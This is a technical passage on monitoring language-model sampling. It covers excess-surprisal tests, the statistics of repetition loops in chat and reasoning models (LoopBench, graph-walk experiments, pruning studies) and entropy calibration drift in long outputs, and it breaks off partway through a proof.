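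The locally typical set was designed for choosing tokens. The sampler ranks tokens by how close their surprisal is to the entropy and keeps the closest ones until their combined probability reaches a chosen level. At a level of 0.2, it would keep only the second token of the toy distribution and discard the most probable one. In a story-writing test with GPT-2 Large, human ratings averaged 4.13 to 4.15 for this sampler and 4.09 to 4.13 for top-k and top-p sampling. The standard errors were 0.02, so the difference in quality was small at best. Because this sampler can remove likely tokens as well as unlikely ones, an engineer monitoring a model can't assume that truncation always lowers surprisal.

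### The excess-surprisal test

To turn the theorem into a test, the engineer divides the total excess surprisal by its standard deviation:

z = Σ (surprisal − entropy) / √[Σ λ²(p_n)]

The software needs to record one more number per position, the variance of surprisal:

λ²(p) = Σ p(x) [log₂ p(x)]² − H(p)²

For the toy distribution, the sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.125 × 9 + 0.125 × 9, or 3.75. Subtracting 1.75² leaves 0.69, so the standard deviation is 0.83 bits. The mean over 400 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.83/√400, or 0.041 bits. The last two columns of the table give the probability of a deviation at least this large in either direction.

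| Mean surprisal, bits | Standard deviations above 1.75 | Normal approximation | Chebyshev bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.80 | 1.2 | 23% | 69% |
| 1.85 | 2.4 | 1.6% | 17% |
| 1.90 | 3.6 | 0.03% | 7.6% |
| 2.00 | 6.0 | about 2 in a billion | 2.8% |

Ordinary chance explains a mean of 1.80 bits but not one of 2.00 bits. The toy distribution would give a mean of exactly 2.00 bits if the software drew tokens at a temperature of 2 but recorded their probabilities at a temperature of 1.

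Smaller mismatches take more tokens to detect. An average excess of 0.25 bits reaches three standard deviations after about 100 tokens, while an excess of 0.05 bits needs about 2,500.

*Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors of machine-written text that use the same score with its sign reversed. The score's terms are steps of a martingale, so a version of the central limit theorem applies and the score is approximately normal for long texts, provided that many positions contribute to the variance and none dominates.

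Chebyshev's bound doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, but it is extremely cautious. Freedman's inequality, a standard result about martingales, can do much better if no single excess is very large. If b is the largest possible excess and v is an upper limit on the total variance, the probability that the total excess reaches t is at most

exp[−t² / (2v + 2bt/3)]

In the toy example, if the mean is 2.00 bits, then t is 100 bits, v is 275 and b is 1.25, so the bound is about 1 in 7 million. If a real vocabulary allows an excess of 33 bits, the bound rises to 2.6 percent, hardly better than Chebyshev's. Truncation lowers the bound by removing the tokens with the largest surprisals.

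### Evidence from real models

Mudireddy and colleagues compared average surprisal with average entropy in outputs from GPT-2 and Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. The GPT-2 outputs were 512 tokens long, and the Llama outputs were either 1,024 or 10,240. They used top-100 sampling and calculated both surprisal and entropy from the rescaled probabilities, which are the ones the tokens were sampled from. In every example they show, the average surprisal stayed within two log-deviations of the average entropy.

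The paper presents only selected examples from a few hundred experiments, along with results from a set of consecutive random seeds to show that the selection was fair. These results support the theorem but don't measure a false-alarm rate. Under the normal approximation, about 5 percent of healthy outputs should be more than two standard deviations from the mean at any given length, but a handful of plots is too few to confirm that figure.

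Text from other sources often failed the test. Under Llama, a magazine article and a passage by OpenAI's o1 Pro had average surprisals several log-deviations above the entropy. The average surprisals of excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* were several log-deviations below it. The average entropy for *Alice* was only 0.11 bits, which Mudireddy and colleagues take as evidence that Llama had memorised the book. They estimate that random sampling would still depart from the excerpt after about 100 tokens, because the small chance of a different token at each step adds up.

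An engineer should therefore exclude tokens that the software inserted rather than sampled from the model, such as search results or the opening words of a reply. Inserting a familiar quotation could push z far below zero, and inserting an unfamiliar document could push it far above.

### When the probabilities are unreliable

Mudireddy and colleagues also give a Chebyshev bound based on the output's own log-deviation, λ. The probability that l and h differ by more than αλ is at most 1/α². Their argument, which they call informal, treats the recorded distributions as fixed and the tokens as independent draws from them. In general, the bound can fail because earlier tokens influence later variances.

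For example, a model could predict the toy distribution until its total excess surprisal was at least two standard deviations above zero, and then give every later token a probability of 1. Neither the excess nor the variance would change after that, so z would stay at or above 2. Random fluctuations reach two standard deviations if they go on long enough, so nearly all very long outputs would end with z at or above 2, although the bound allows only a quarter of them to do so.

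Real models have a milder form of this dependence. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave Llama-3.1-70B the same prefix with different next tokens. The entropy at the following position rose roughly linearly with the amount by which the token's surprisal exceeded the entropy at its own position. An engineer can restore the guarantee by ending the sum just before its total variance would pass a preset value, instead of after a fixed number of tokens. The variance at each position is known before the software draws the token, so the decision to stop there can't depend on that draw.

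A bigger practical problem is that the normal approximation is inaccurate when predictions are nearly certain. The collapsed distribution (0.997, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001) has an entropy of 0.03 bits, and its surprisal has a standard deviation of 0.54 bits. About 30 percent of 400-token outputs contain no rare token, and almost all the surprisal in the rest comes from a few positions. An output with five rare tokens has a z of about 3.5. Under the normal approximation, the probability of a score that high is 0.03 percent, but the true probability is about 0.8 percent, roughly 30 times higher.

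Chat models often predict with this much certainty when working normally. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that the median entropy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's predictions was 0.02 nats (0.03 bits) on its own replies, compared with 1.74 nats (2.5 bits) on web text. So a 400-token reply may contain far fewer than 400 positions that matter to the test.

Related scores have similar problems. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), which covers hidden statistical marks in generated text, reports that the normal approximation is inaccurate for short or repetitive passages and replaces it with exact calculations. *T-Detect* (2025), a method for recognising machine-written text that someone has altered to avoid detection, uses Student's t-distribution, under which extreme scores are less improbable than under a normal distribution.

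For the excess-surprisal test, simulation is simpler. In *Fast-DetectGPT*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) estimate a mean and a variance by drawing 10,000 alternative tokens at each position while keeping the prefix fixed, which takes no extra model calls. An engineer who has stored the distributions can instead add up the surprisals in each simulated output and see where the real total ranks among the 10,000. This reproduces the skew that the normal approximation misses, but it can't measure probabilities much below 1 in 10,000. It also treats the recorded distributions as fixed, so a better check is to generate new healthy outputs from the same prompts and see how z varies among them.

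### Testing many windows

A healthy output with more windows is more likely to fail the test in at least one of them by chance, so the threshold has to rise with the number of windows. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of windows and remains valid when windows overlap.

An output of 1,000 tokens has 937 overlapping windows of 64 tokens. Keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 1 percent requires a rate of about 1 in 94,000 for each window. Under the normal approximation, this raises the threshold from 2.6 to 4.4 standard deviations. For the toy distribution, a window's mean surprisal would have to differ from the entropy by 0.46 bits instead of 0.27.

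Chebyshev's bound is useless here because it would require 306 standard deviations, or 32 bits, and no token in the toy distribution has a surprisal above 3 bits.

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary for neighbouring windows, which share 63 of their 64 tokens. The engineer can set a less strict threshold by recording the most extreme window score in each of many healthy outputs and choosing the value that only 1 percent of those scores exceed. This also avoids relying on the normal approximation in windows where the model is nearly certain of its predictions. An alarm that runs while the model is still writing needs its own correction, because each new token gives it another chance to fire.

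### Greedy decoding fails without a fault

Greedy decoding always takes the token with the lowest surprisal. Entropy is an average of all the surprisals, so it can't be lower than the smallest one. The excess is therefore never positive, and it is zero only when all the tokens with nonzero probability are equally likely. In the toy distribution, each greedy token has an excess of −0.75 bits, and after 400 tokens the mean surprisal is 18 standard deviations below the entropy.

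The software is working correctly in this case, but the engineer has tested greedy tokens against a distribution that the decoder didn't sample from. Under the actual sampling distribution, there is no randomness to test, so the score is zero divided by zero.

Lowering the temperature has a similar but weaker effect. If the software draws from the toy distribution at t = 0.5 but records the raw probabilities, the average surprisal is 1.36 bits. After 400 tokens, that is more than nine standard deviations below the entropy.

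Bao and colleagues reverse the sign of the score, and their machine-written passages typically scored around 3, meaning that surprisal was about three standard deviations below the entropy. Tokens drawn from the same distribution that scores them have an expected excess of zero, so a consistent score of 3 implies that the passages were drawn from a different distribution. Truncation or a low temperature would have this effect and may explain the result, which Bao and colleagues attribute to models' tendency to choose probable tokens.

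The test can also miss a mismatch. Suppose a faulty sampler never draws the fourth token of the toy distribution and draws the third twice as often as it should. Both tokens have a surprisal of 3 bits, so the average surprisal remains 1.75 and z shows nothing unusual. By the log-loss identity, if the tokens really come from R while the log records P, the average excess surprisal is

H(R) + KL(R, P) − H(P)

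Here H(R) is 1.5 bits and the KL divergence is 0.25 bits, which add up to H(P), 1.75 bits. Comparing how often the sampler draws each token with that token's recorded probability would reveal this fault.

### Loops and gibberish can pass

The test checks whether the software drew the tokens from the recorded distributions, not whether the model's predictions were good. Text drawn from those distributions therefore passes, apart from the occasional false alarm, even if it is a loop or complete gibberish.

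If a model gives all 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability, every token's surprisal is 16.6 bits, and so is the entropy. The excess of surprisal over entropy is then zero at every position, even though the output is a random string. Tokens drawn from a collapsed distribution also pass the test, because they are typical of that distribution. Mudireddy and colleagues saw this in some of Llama's longest outputs, which were repetitive and ungrammatical but had an average surprisal close to their average entropy.

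Passing the test doesn't prove that the tokens came from the recorded distributions, because human writing can pass too. Bao and colleagues found that human passages scored close to zero on average. Meister and colleagues found that the excess surprisal of human text was centred near zero under models trained for the same kind of writing.

Whether a loop passes the test depends on how certain the model is of each repeated token. In the two-token model, the run has a 10 percent chance of ending at each token. A string of 400 identical tokens then has a surprisal nearly seven standard deviations below the entropy, so it fails. If the repeated token instead has a probability of 0.999 each time, the model has a 67 percent chance of producing the same string, and z is only −0.6, so the loop passes.

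## Telling a repetition loop from justified certainty

Low raw entropy usually reveals a repetition loop that has passed the excess-surprisal test, but many correct stretches of text have equally low entropy. An engineer who finds a window with mean entropy near zero still has to work out whether the model is looping or its certainty is justified.

### Near-zero entropy that does no harm

If a user pastes in a contract and asks for clause 12, almost every token of the answer has only one correct value. Computer code is full of closing brackets and boilerplate that the grammar of the language requires. Fixed phrases are similarly predictable, so after "the United States of", nearly all the probability falls on "America". In a requested list, the model may be certain of every number and line break and uncertain only at the start of each item.

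Some correct outputs repeat the same text exactly, as when a user asks for the same sentence a hundred times. The decimal expansion of 1/7 is 0.142857142857…, so a model that correctly computes 500 digits will write the same six digits 83 times. These outputs become failures only if the model continues after the task is complete.

Training also changes what counts as low entropy. A base model has learned only to predict text, and developers tune it on instructions and preferred answers to make a chat model. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon*, measured the effect with the branching factor, which is 2 raised to the average entropy in bits, or the number of equally likely tokens that would produce the same uncertainty. In their most striking example, tuning reduced the branching factor from about 12 to 1.2, or from 3.6 bits to 0.26 bits. An alarm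 threshold of 0.5 bits is far below that base model's average but above the tuned model's, so the alarm would fire on the tuned model's ordinary text. The branching factor also tended to fall as an output went on, so a window late in an output needs a baseline from late in healthy outputs.

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, and the working and the answer need separate baselines. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) measured the share of tokens whose log probability was above the average for their output. This share was 3 to 20 percent higher in the final answer than in the working, as one would expect once the model has settled on a solution.

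### How a loop feeds itself

A harmful loop usually begins with an ordinary choice and then strengthens itself:

1. The model reaches a prefix where repeating an earlier phrase is one of several plausible continuations, and the software picks it.
2. The prefix now contains the phrase twice. The network draws on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. Some of its components, known as induction heads, find earlier occurrences of the current token and raise the probability of whatever came next.
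3. Since the same token came next each time, its probability rises and the entropy falls.
4. The software picks that token again, which adds another copy to the prefix and strengthens the effect in the next round.

Holtzman and colleagues described this feedback in GPT-2, where the probability of a phrase rose with each repetition for the great majority of phrases they tried. In *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), Xu, Liu and colleagues found the same effect for whole sentences. It was usually stronger for sentences to which the model already assigned a high probability.

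The effect persists in newer models. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied pruned models, which have had parts of their network removed so they need less computing power. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of consecutive sentences from Wikipedia articles, repeated the second sentence ten times, and recorded the probability of each repeated token. In a pruned Llama model trained with ordinary distillation, this probability quickly rose to a high level and stayed there. Because the researchers supplied the repetition themselves, the experiment shows how repetition affects the predictions but not how often a model starts repeating.

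Lee and colleagues also measured how often loops occur. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and had it write 200 more. An output counted as a loop if one repeated segment dominated it.

| Model | Loops with top-p sampling | Loops with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 5.9% | 26.6% |
| Narrower layers | 12.4% | 63.1% |
| Fewer layers | 15.4% | 63.7% |

Pruning more than doubled the rate of loops, but the pruned models had also received extra training on a small set of instructions, which may account for part of the difference. According to Lee and colleagues, loops can become more common while perplexity and test accuracy stay almost unchanged, so neither measure can safely replace checking the outputs.

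### The arithmetic of leaving a loop

Suppose a model is repeating a 20-token sequence and gives each repeated token a probability of 0.999. The probability of completing another round is 0.999²⁰, or about 98 percent. On average, the output leaves the loop after 1,000 tokens, or 50 rounds.

| Probability of each repeated token | Probability of another 20-token round | Average tokens before leaving |
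|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12% | 10 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 100 |
| 0.999 | 98% | 1,000 |
| 0.9999 | 99.8% | 10,000 |

The last two rows look almost identical on an entropy chart. If a single alternative holds the remaining probability, their entropies are 0.011 and 0.0015 bits, but the average stay in the loop differs by a factor of ten. Plotting the probability of leaving the loop on a logarithmic scale shows this difference more clearly. The recorded probabilities need more precision than bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format that rounds 0.999 to exactly 1.

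These averages assume that the probability of leaving the loop stays fixed. If self-reinforcement halves that probability after every round, starting from 2 percent, the chances add up to only about 4 percent, so about 96 percent of such outputs never leave the loop.

Sampling settings also strongly affect how long a repetition loop lasts. If the repeating token has a probability of 0.999 and one alternative has the remaining 0.001, the loop lasts 1,000 tokens on average at a temperature of 1, about 19,000 at 0.7, and about 100 at 1.5. Under greedy decoding, the loop ends only if another token becomes the most probable.

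Top-p sampling can close the exit completely. With p = 0.95, a token whose probability is 0.95 or more is the only one that the software keeps. Once every position in the cycle reaches that level, the output can't leave, even though the raw entropy may still be 0.3 bits or more per token. Lee and colleagues express this with a formula for the probability of staying in the loop for one more token:

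persistence = a / (a + e)

Among the tokens that top-p sampling keeps, a is the total probability of those that continue the loop, and e, the escape mass, is the total probability of those that leave it. Spreading a little more probability over thousands of very unlikely tokens would raise the raw entropy without helping the output escape the loop, because top-p sampling discards those tokens.

The same paper separates the risk of entering a loop from the risk of staying in it. For a single visit, the probability of a long repetition is at most the probability of entering multiplied by the highest persistence raised to the number of tokens required. If 10 percent of outputs enter a loop and a serious one takes 150 tokens, a persistence of 0.999 gives a limit of 8.6 percent. At 0.99 the limit is 2.2 percent, and at 0.95 it is about 0.005 percent. A small reduction in persistence can therefore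 lower the limit far more than halving the number of entries, which would only halve it. The calculation doesn't cover repeated entries, which give an output more than one chance of a long repetition.

### Loops in reasoning models

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a test designed to provoke loops. It has 700 problems, 100 for each of seven tasks. Three tasks require precise arithmetic: square roots, long division and Newton's method of successive approximation. The other four require keeping track of many steps or possibilities: the Tower of Hanoi, truth-teller puzzles, path planning and logical paradoxes. The arithmetic problems ask for at most 500 digits, so that a long calculation can be distinguished from one that never ends.

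Duan and colleagues counted numerical loops, in which digits repeat, separately from statement loops, in which sentences repeat. The last column shows the loop rate on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest for school students.

| Model | Numerical | Statement | LoopBench total | AIME total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
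| QwQ-32B | 24.3% | 5.8% | 30.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 24.8% | 0.6% | 25.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model without long reasoning, looped on digits about as often as QwQ-32B but almost never on statements. The other base and chat models in the test followed the same pattern, which suggests that statement loops are linked to the behavior of reasoning models. These rates describe 2025 models on problems chosen to cause trouble, and the instructions told each model to show every step, which lengthens the output. The commercial models ran with their default settings and the open ones with settings the researchers chose, so the gap between the two groups is only approximate.

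When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B began to loop, its largest logit jumped and its entropy fell towards zero. Its activations for the same token also became more alike from one repetition to the next. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, rose to nearly 1 in the later repetitions.

Duan and colleagues averaged the final-layer activations over each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 groups. Before any text repeated exactly, the model was already in a statement loop, cycling through the same few groups and writing sentences that expressed the same ideas in different words. A search for repeated strings would find nothing at this stage, and entropy need not be low, because each idea can be phrased in many ways.

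Words such as "But" and "Wait" also clustered just before the repetition. These are points where the model is unsure which way to go, so their entropy is high. Comparing 50 looping outputs with 50 normal ones, Duan and colleagues found that both the frequency of such words and the attention they received peaked in the stretch before a loop. They describe a model that can't solve the problem but doesn't stop either, so it keeps starting again. (They also built an early-warning detector on this pattern.)

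A "Wait" can mark either useful self-correction or needless doubt. In one output that Zeng and colleagues examined, the two early ones, at positions 54 and 103, were part of useful corrections. The one at position 575 marked confusion and hesitation, and the one at position 1,273 expressed doubt about a step that had already been confirmed, which added about 700 tokens. The early two had log probabilities 0.47 and 0.22 standard deviations above the output's average, while the late two were about 4 standard deviations below it. This is only one output, but it suggests that a very surprising "Wait" late in the working deserves more attention than a routine one near the start.

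Numerical loops built up differently. A calculation such as a square root can produce a long run of zeros or a repeating group of digits, which soon fills the recent part of the prefix. The repetition is correct at first, so no single token marks the point where the model's certainty stops being justified.

### Temperature, model size and errors in learning

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) asked whether randomness fixes loops or only hides them. They ran nine open reasoning models on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, generating 20 outputs per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted an output as a loop if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

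Every model looped at low temperatures and looped less as temperature rose. Within each family, smaller models looped more. Under greedy decoding, the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76 percent of outputs at 1.5 billion parameters, 49 percent at 7 billion and 37 percent at 32 billion. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent, although its developers trained it on the outputs of QwQ-32B, which looped in 4 percent. A student that learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher, so the difference must come from errors in what the student learned.

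Duan and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant link between model size and looping. Part of the reason may be that they counted two types of loop, which changed differently with size. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3 reasoning model, statement loops fell from 10.4 to 4.3 percent while numerical loops rose from 18.9 to 26.4 percent, so the total hardly changed. Statement loops also became rarer with size in the distilled Qwen models. Pipis and colleagues used contest problems, which need few long strings of digits, so the loops they counted were probably mostly statement loops.

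Harder problems usually caused more looping. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51 percent of attempts at the hardest problems and on 13 percent at the easiest. The Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easier problems, where they more often found the answer and then got stuck repeating lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text."

Pipis and colleagues explain the link to difficulty with a small proof. Suppose that the next step in the training data is an easy, circular one, such as restating the problem, with probability p. Otherwise it is the one step that makes progress, which depends on the context. If the model can't identify that step among n candidates, its best prediction gives the circular step probability p and each candidate (1 − p)/n. With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the circular step gets 0.3 and each of the other five gets 0.14. Greedy decoding will therefore select the circular step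 every time and loop, although the training data makes progress 70 percent of the time.

They tested this by training small networks to walk through a graph. From a start node, the walk leads to a junction with five branches, one of which ends at the goal. At every node, the training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. The only hard step was choosing the right branch. Under greedy decoding, the network kept going back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5 percent of attempts, compared with 20 percent for picking a branch at random. The loops disappeared when the branches were shorter, which made the choice easier to learn.

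An idealized version of this loop has no entropy collapse. A model with the probabilities above has an entropy of 2.5 bits at the junction and 0.9 bits at the start node, so the mean is 1.7 bits per token while greedy decoding alternates between the two forever. An alarm triggered only by low entropy would not detect this loop.

Self-reinforcement can then make the model more certain. When Pipis and colleagues made one training walk in every 1,000 an endless loop, the model's probability of returning to the start rose towards 1 as a loop went on. Without those walks, the probability stayed roughly constant or drifted down. Real training data contains some text that repeats many times, so a language model may also learn to become more certain as repetition continues.

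Temperature ended most of the loops but didn't correct the errors. In a version of the task in which the training walks also explored wrong branches, sampling at a temperature of 1 gave walks averaging 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. OpenThinker3 models similarly wrote longer chains than their teacher even at high temperatures. (Pipis and colleagues retrained the small networks after a reader pointed out an error in how they handled padding, and their main conclusions held.)

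Loops can also arise when no step is hard. In another version, all five branches were equally good choices in the training data, and the network learned probabilities close to the correct 0.2. But its small errors were consistent, so the same branch had the highest probability on 80 percent of consecutive visits to the junction. Greedy decoding kept re-entering branches that had already failed and succeeded in only 44 percent of attempts. In this version, a little randomness fixed the problem, raising the success rate to about 99 percent, and at a temperature of 1 the walks were as short as they should be.

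### Weighing the explanations

The decoding method matters, since the same model can loop constantly under greedy decoding and rarely at a higher temperature. But it doesn't explain why QwQ-32B and its student behave so differently under the same settings, or why numerical loops continued at temperature 1 in LoopBench. Whether the output loops also depends on the probabilities the model learned, because decoding only determines how strictly the output follows them.

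The strongest evidence about training data comes from the graph task, where Pipis and colleagues changed the data and the behaviour changed. The evidence for full-sized models is indirect. Reasoning models, which learn from text full of restarting and rechecking, produce many more statement loops than chat models, but they also write longer outputs and differ in other ways.

Duan and colleagues attribute the persistence of loops to attention. Their model attended mostly to the first few tokens and the most recent 128. Once repetition fills the recent part of the prefix, the model draws mostly on the repetition. This explanation fits the rising probabilities, but the evidence is correlational. Attention to repeated tokens would also increase if something else had caused the loop, because there are more of them.

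The changes in the activations are better evidence that a loop exists than of why it began. A simple classifier separated looping from normal activations with at least 99 percent accuracy in two models. But text that repeats exactly is bound to produce similar activations, so the classifier may detect little more than a string search would. The cycling before verbatim repetition is more informative because a string search can't find it.

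It is still unclear how suddenly a model becomes certain when it starts to loop. Duan and colleagues describe entropy falling as soon as the loop begins. Pipis and colleagues found that predictions looked fairly normal at first and that the probability of the most likely token then climbed towards 1. Each account rests on two plotted outputs from one model, so engineers should be prepared for either pattern.

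### Checks that separate the two

When near-certainty is justified, the engineer can predict from the task where it will end, such as at the end of a copied passage or after the last requested repetition or digit. A loop often continues until it reaches the software's token limit. No fixed number of tokens separates the two in every task, because copying a long file can take thousands of tokens at near-zero entropy.

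**Repeated text.** A string search needs a strict threshold. Pipis and colleagues varied theirs and found that the share of greedy outputs counted as loops changed greatly:

| Model | 10 tokens, 10 times | 10 tokens, 20 times | 30 tokens, 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 89% | 80% | 76% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 84% | 59% | 30% |
| QwQ-32B | 49% | 16% | 4% |

Nearly all the outputs that only the loosest rule caught turned out to be harmless when read, such as solutions that kept using the same algebraic expression. But a strict rule catches loops late, since 20 copies of a 30-token sequence take up at least 600 tokens if they don't overlap.

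Lee and colleagues measure coverage, the share of an output that one repeated segment fills. A 20-token sentence that appears five times in 200 tokens has a coverage of 50 percent, above their limit of 30 percent. Coverage works for shorter outputs, but it may miss a loop at the end of a long one unless the engineer computes it over a window.

The location of the matches helps distinguish copying from a loop. A passage copied from the prompt matches the prompt once, and the match moves steadily forward through it. A loop matches the output's own recent text at distances of one cycle, two cycles, three cycles and so on.

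**Variation in log probability.** In a loop where every token has a probability of about 0.999, each token's surprisal is about 0.0014 bits and the values hardly vary. In a list where every twentieth token starts a new item with a surprisal of 4 bits and the others have almost none, the mean is 0.2 bits but the standard deviation is 0.87 bits. A loop that has just started may also have an uncertain token in each cycle. Comparing the same position across cycles often distinguishes such a loop from a list, because surprisal at that position falls in a self-reinforcing loop, whereas each new list item brings new content. Surprisal varies as little in verbatim copying as in an established loop, so this check can't distinguish those two.

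Judging variation relative to the output's own average is risky because it can make a loop look like confident reasoning. Zeng and colleagues subtract the output's average log probability from each token's log probability and divide by the standard deviation. They found that outputs with more above-average tokens tended to be more accurate and shorter. In a loop, however, a large share of above-average tokens can be a sign of failure. If 1,000 normal tokens average 1 bit of surprisal and 9,000 loop tokens follow at 0.0014 bits each, the overall mean is about 0.1 bits. Every loop token then has an above-average log probability, so at least 90 percent of the output looks like confident reasoning.

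An engineer can test for a loop by deleting all but one round of the repetition from the prefix and having the model predict the next token again. If the uncertainty returns, the certainty came from the repetition. If the user asked for a hundred copies of a sentence, or if the output is copying a document in the prompt, the model should stay nearly certain, because the request or document is still in the prompt.

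Lee and colleagues tried an even smaller change. They generated 1,000 outputs from the unpruned model, found the onset of each loop, replaced its first two tokens using the two most probable candidates at each position, and had the model regenerate the rest. The share of outputs with loops fell from 26.6 to 10.8 percent under greedy decoding and from 5.9 to 0.7 percent under sampling. The greedy result is clearer because greedy decoding would normally have reproduced the same loop. With sampling, some outputs might have avoided it on a second attempt anyway.

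A stronger model can provide another check, but only if it starts early enough. Pipis and colleagues cut off an output from OpenThinker3-1.5B just before its final loop and had QwQ-32B continue it. All five of QwQ-32B's greedy continuations avoided the loop, while all five of OpenThinker3-1.5B's got stuck. At a temperature of 0.7, 34 of 50 continuations from QwQ-32B contained a useful idea, compared with 1 of 50 from OpenThinker3-1.5B.

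On another problem, the teacher continued the student's output from a point where the student had already gone in circles for a long time and had started to repeat one line. All five of the teacher's greedy continuations got stuck in the same loop. A low KL divergence between two models late in a repetitive output doesn't show that the repetition is justified, because the prefix can lead both models into the loop. The engineer should compare their predictions from the onset of the repetition or earlier.

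### Breaking loops and preventing them

Raising the temperature is the simplest remedy while a model is running, but Duan and colleagues warn that it can make reasoning less accurate. A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. One common form subtracts a fixed amount from a token's logit for each previous appearance. If a repeated token has a probability of 0.999 and there is only one alternative, its logit is 6.9 nats higher, so a penalty of 0.5 would cancel the difference after 14 appearances. But the word "the" can appear 14 times in a few hundred tokens of ordinary English, and code has to repeat brackets and variable names, so the penalty can also damage outputs in which low entropy was justified.

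Going back to where the loop began is more precise. When the software detects a loop, it can delete the repeated text, choose a different likely token at that point, and continue. The two-token experiment suggests that this will often work, although four in ten of the greedy loops continued or were replaced by new ones. If the trouble began with sentences that repeated the same idea in different words, the software may have to go back further than the first exact repetition.

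Training can make loops less common. In the graph task with five equally good branches, Pipis and colleagues lowered the probability of revisiting a branch by 0.1 in the training walks. Greedy decoding then never revisited a branch and always reached the goal. They also suggest giving student models hints at the steps in a teacher's reasoning that are hardest to learn, but they haven't tested this.

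Lee and colleagues tested two training methods on pruned models. FOCUS changes distillation to put more weight on tokens to which the teacher assigns a very high or very low probability. RePAIR collects outputs in which the pruned model loops, has the unpruned model write a better continuation from the point where the loop starts, and trains the pruned model to prefer that continuation. With ordinary distillation, 7.3 percent of outputs from a pruned Llama-3.1-8B were loops. RePAIR alone reduced this to 2.2 percent, FOCUS alone to 1.7 percent, and the two together to 0.6 percent. About 4,000 pairs of continuations were enough for most of RePAIR's benefit.

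The combined method raised perplexity from 21.7 to 23.1, an increase in log loss of about 0.09 bits per token. A developer choosing by log loss alone would have picked the model that loops about 13 times as often.

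## Measuring the drift of long outputs away from human text

A long output can also fail in the opposite way to a repetition loop. The model's predictions spread over more and more tokens as the text grows, and the text stops making sense. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to measure this by comparing a model's entropy on its own outputs with its log loss on human text.

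One of their samples begins as a press release about Bluepoint Games, a company in Vancouver. Over the next few sentences, the company's name changes to BlueKai, BluetoothQ and BlueMountain, and its location changes to Redwood City, California. They chose openings that led to unusually long outputs, so this isn't an average case. Such a text can pass the excess-surprisal test, so detecting the drift requires a reference outside the output.

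### Entropy calibration

A model is entropy calibrated if its average entropy on its own outputs equals its log loss on human text:

calibration error = entropy on own outputs − log loss on human text

Both terms use the same model's probabilities, but the first is computed on prefixes the model generated and the second on prefixes people wrote. A perfect model would have a calibration error of zero, because both terms would equal the entropy of human text. A positive error means the model is more uncertain on its own text than its performance on human text justifies, and a negative error means it is too certain.

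Plotting both terms by position shows where the error arises:

1. Collect human texts of the kind the model should write, and split each into an opening and a continuation.
2. Feed the model each opening and its human continuation. Record the surprisal of every token in the continuation, and average over texts at each position. This gives the log-loss curve.
3. Have the model continue the same openings at a temperature of 1, with no truncation or penalties. Record the entropy at every position and average over outputs. This gives the entropy curve.
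4. Plot the two curves together. The gap between them is the calibration error at each position.

A precise estimate of the average entropy at a given position requires many outputs. If the entropy has a standard deviation of 3 bits across outputs, the standard error of the average is 0.3 bits with 100 outputs and 0.04 bits with 5,000.

The model's context at the first position is a human opening in both cases, so accumulated errors can't explain a gap there. Such a gap points to tuning, the sampling settings or unsuitable human texts. A gap that starts near zero and widens indicates drift.

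*Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports that in many English sources, the surprisal of human text keeps falling as the model gets more context, up to at least 10,000 characters. If the entropy of a model's output stays level over that distance, the output may therefore already be drifting away from human text.

Braverman and colleagues applied the method to four models. They generated more than 500 outputs from each and used the entropy at the 700th token to estimate the level at which entropy would settle. The table gives their results as perplexities, with the rise converted to bits.

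| Model and training text | Human text | Own output, token 700 | Rise, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 | 0.73 |
| Transformer, Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 | 0.30 |
| GPT-2, web pages | 23.7 | 61.2 | 1.37 |

An LSTM is an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. GPT-2 had the lowest perplexity on human text but the largest rise, so good next-token prediction did not guarantee stable long outputs. OpenAI hadn't released GPT-2's training data, so GPT-2's human-text figure comes from several *New York Times* articles.

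### How far a small error can grow

Braverman and colleagues also proved a limit on the drift. Let ε be the average KL divergence per token from human text to the model, T the length of the output and M the size of the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the calibration error per token is at most

√[2ε(T + 1)] × [ln M + ln(1/ε)/T]

The proof has three steps:

1. The model's KL divergence over a whole output is up to Tε.
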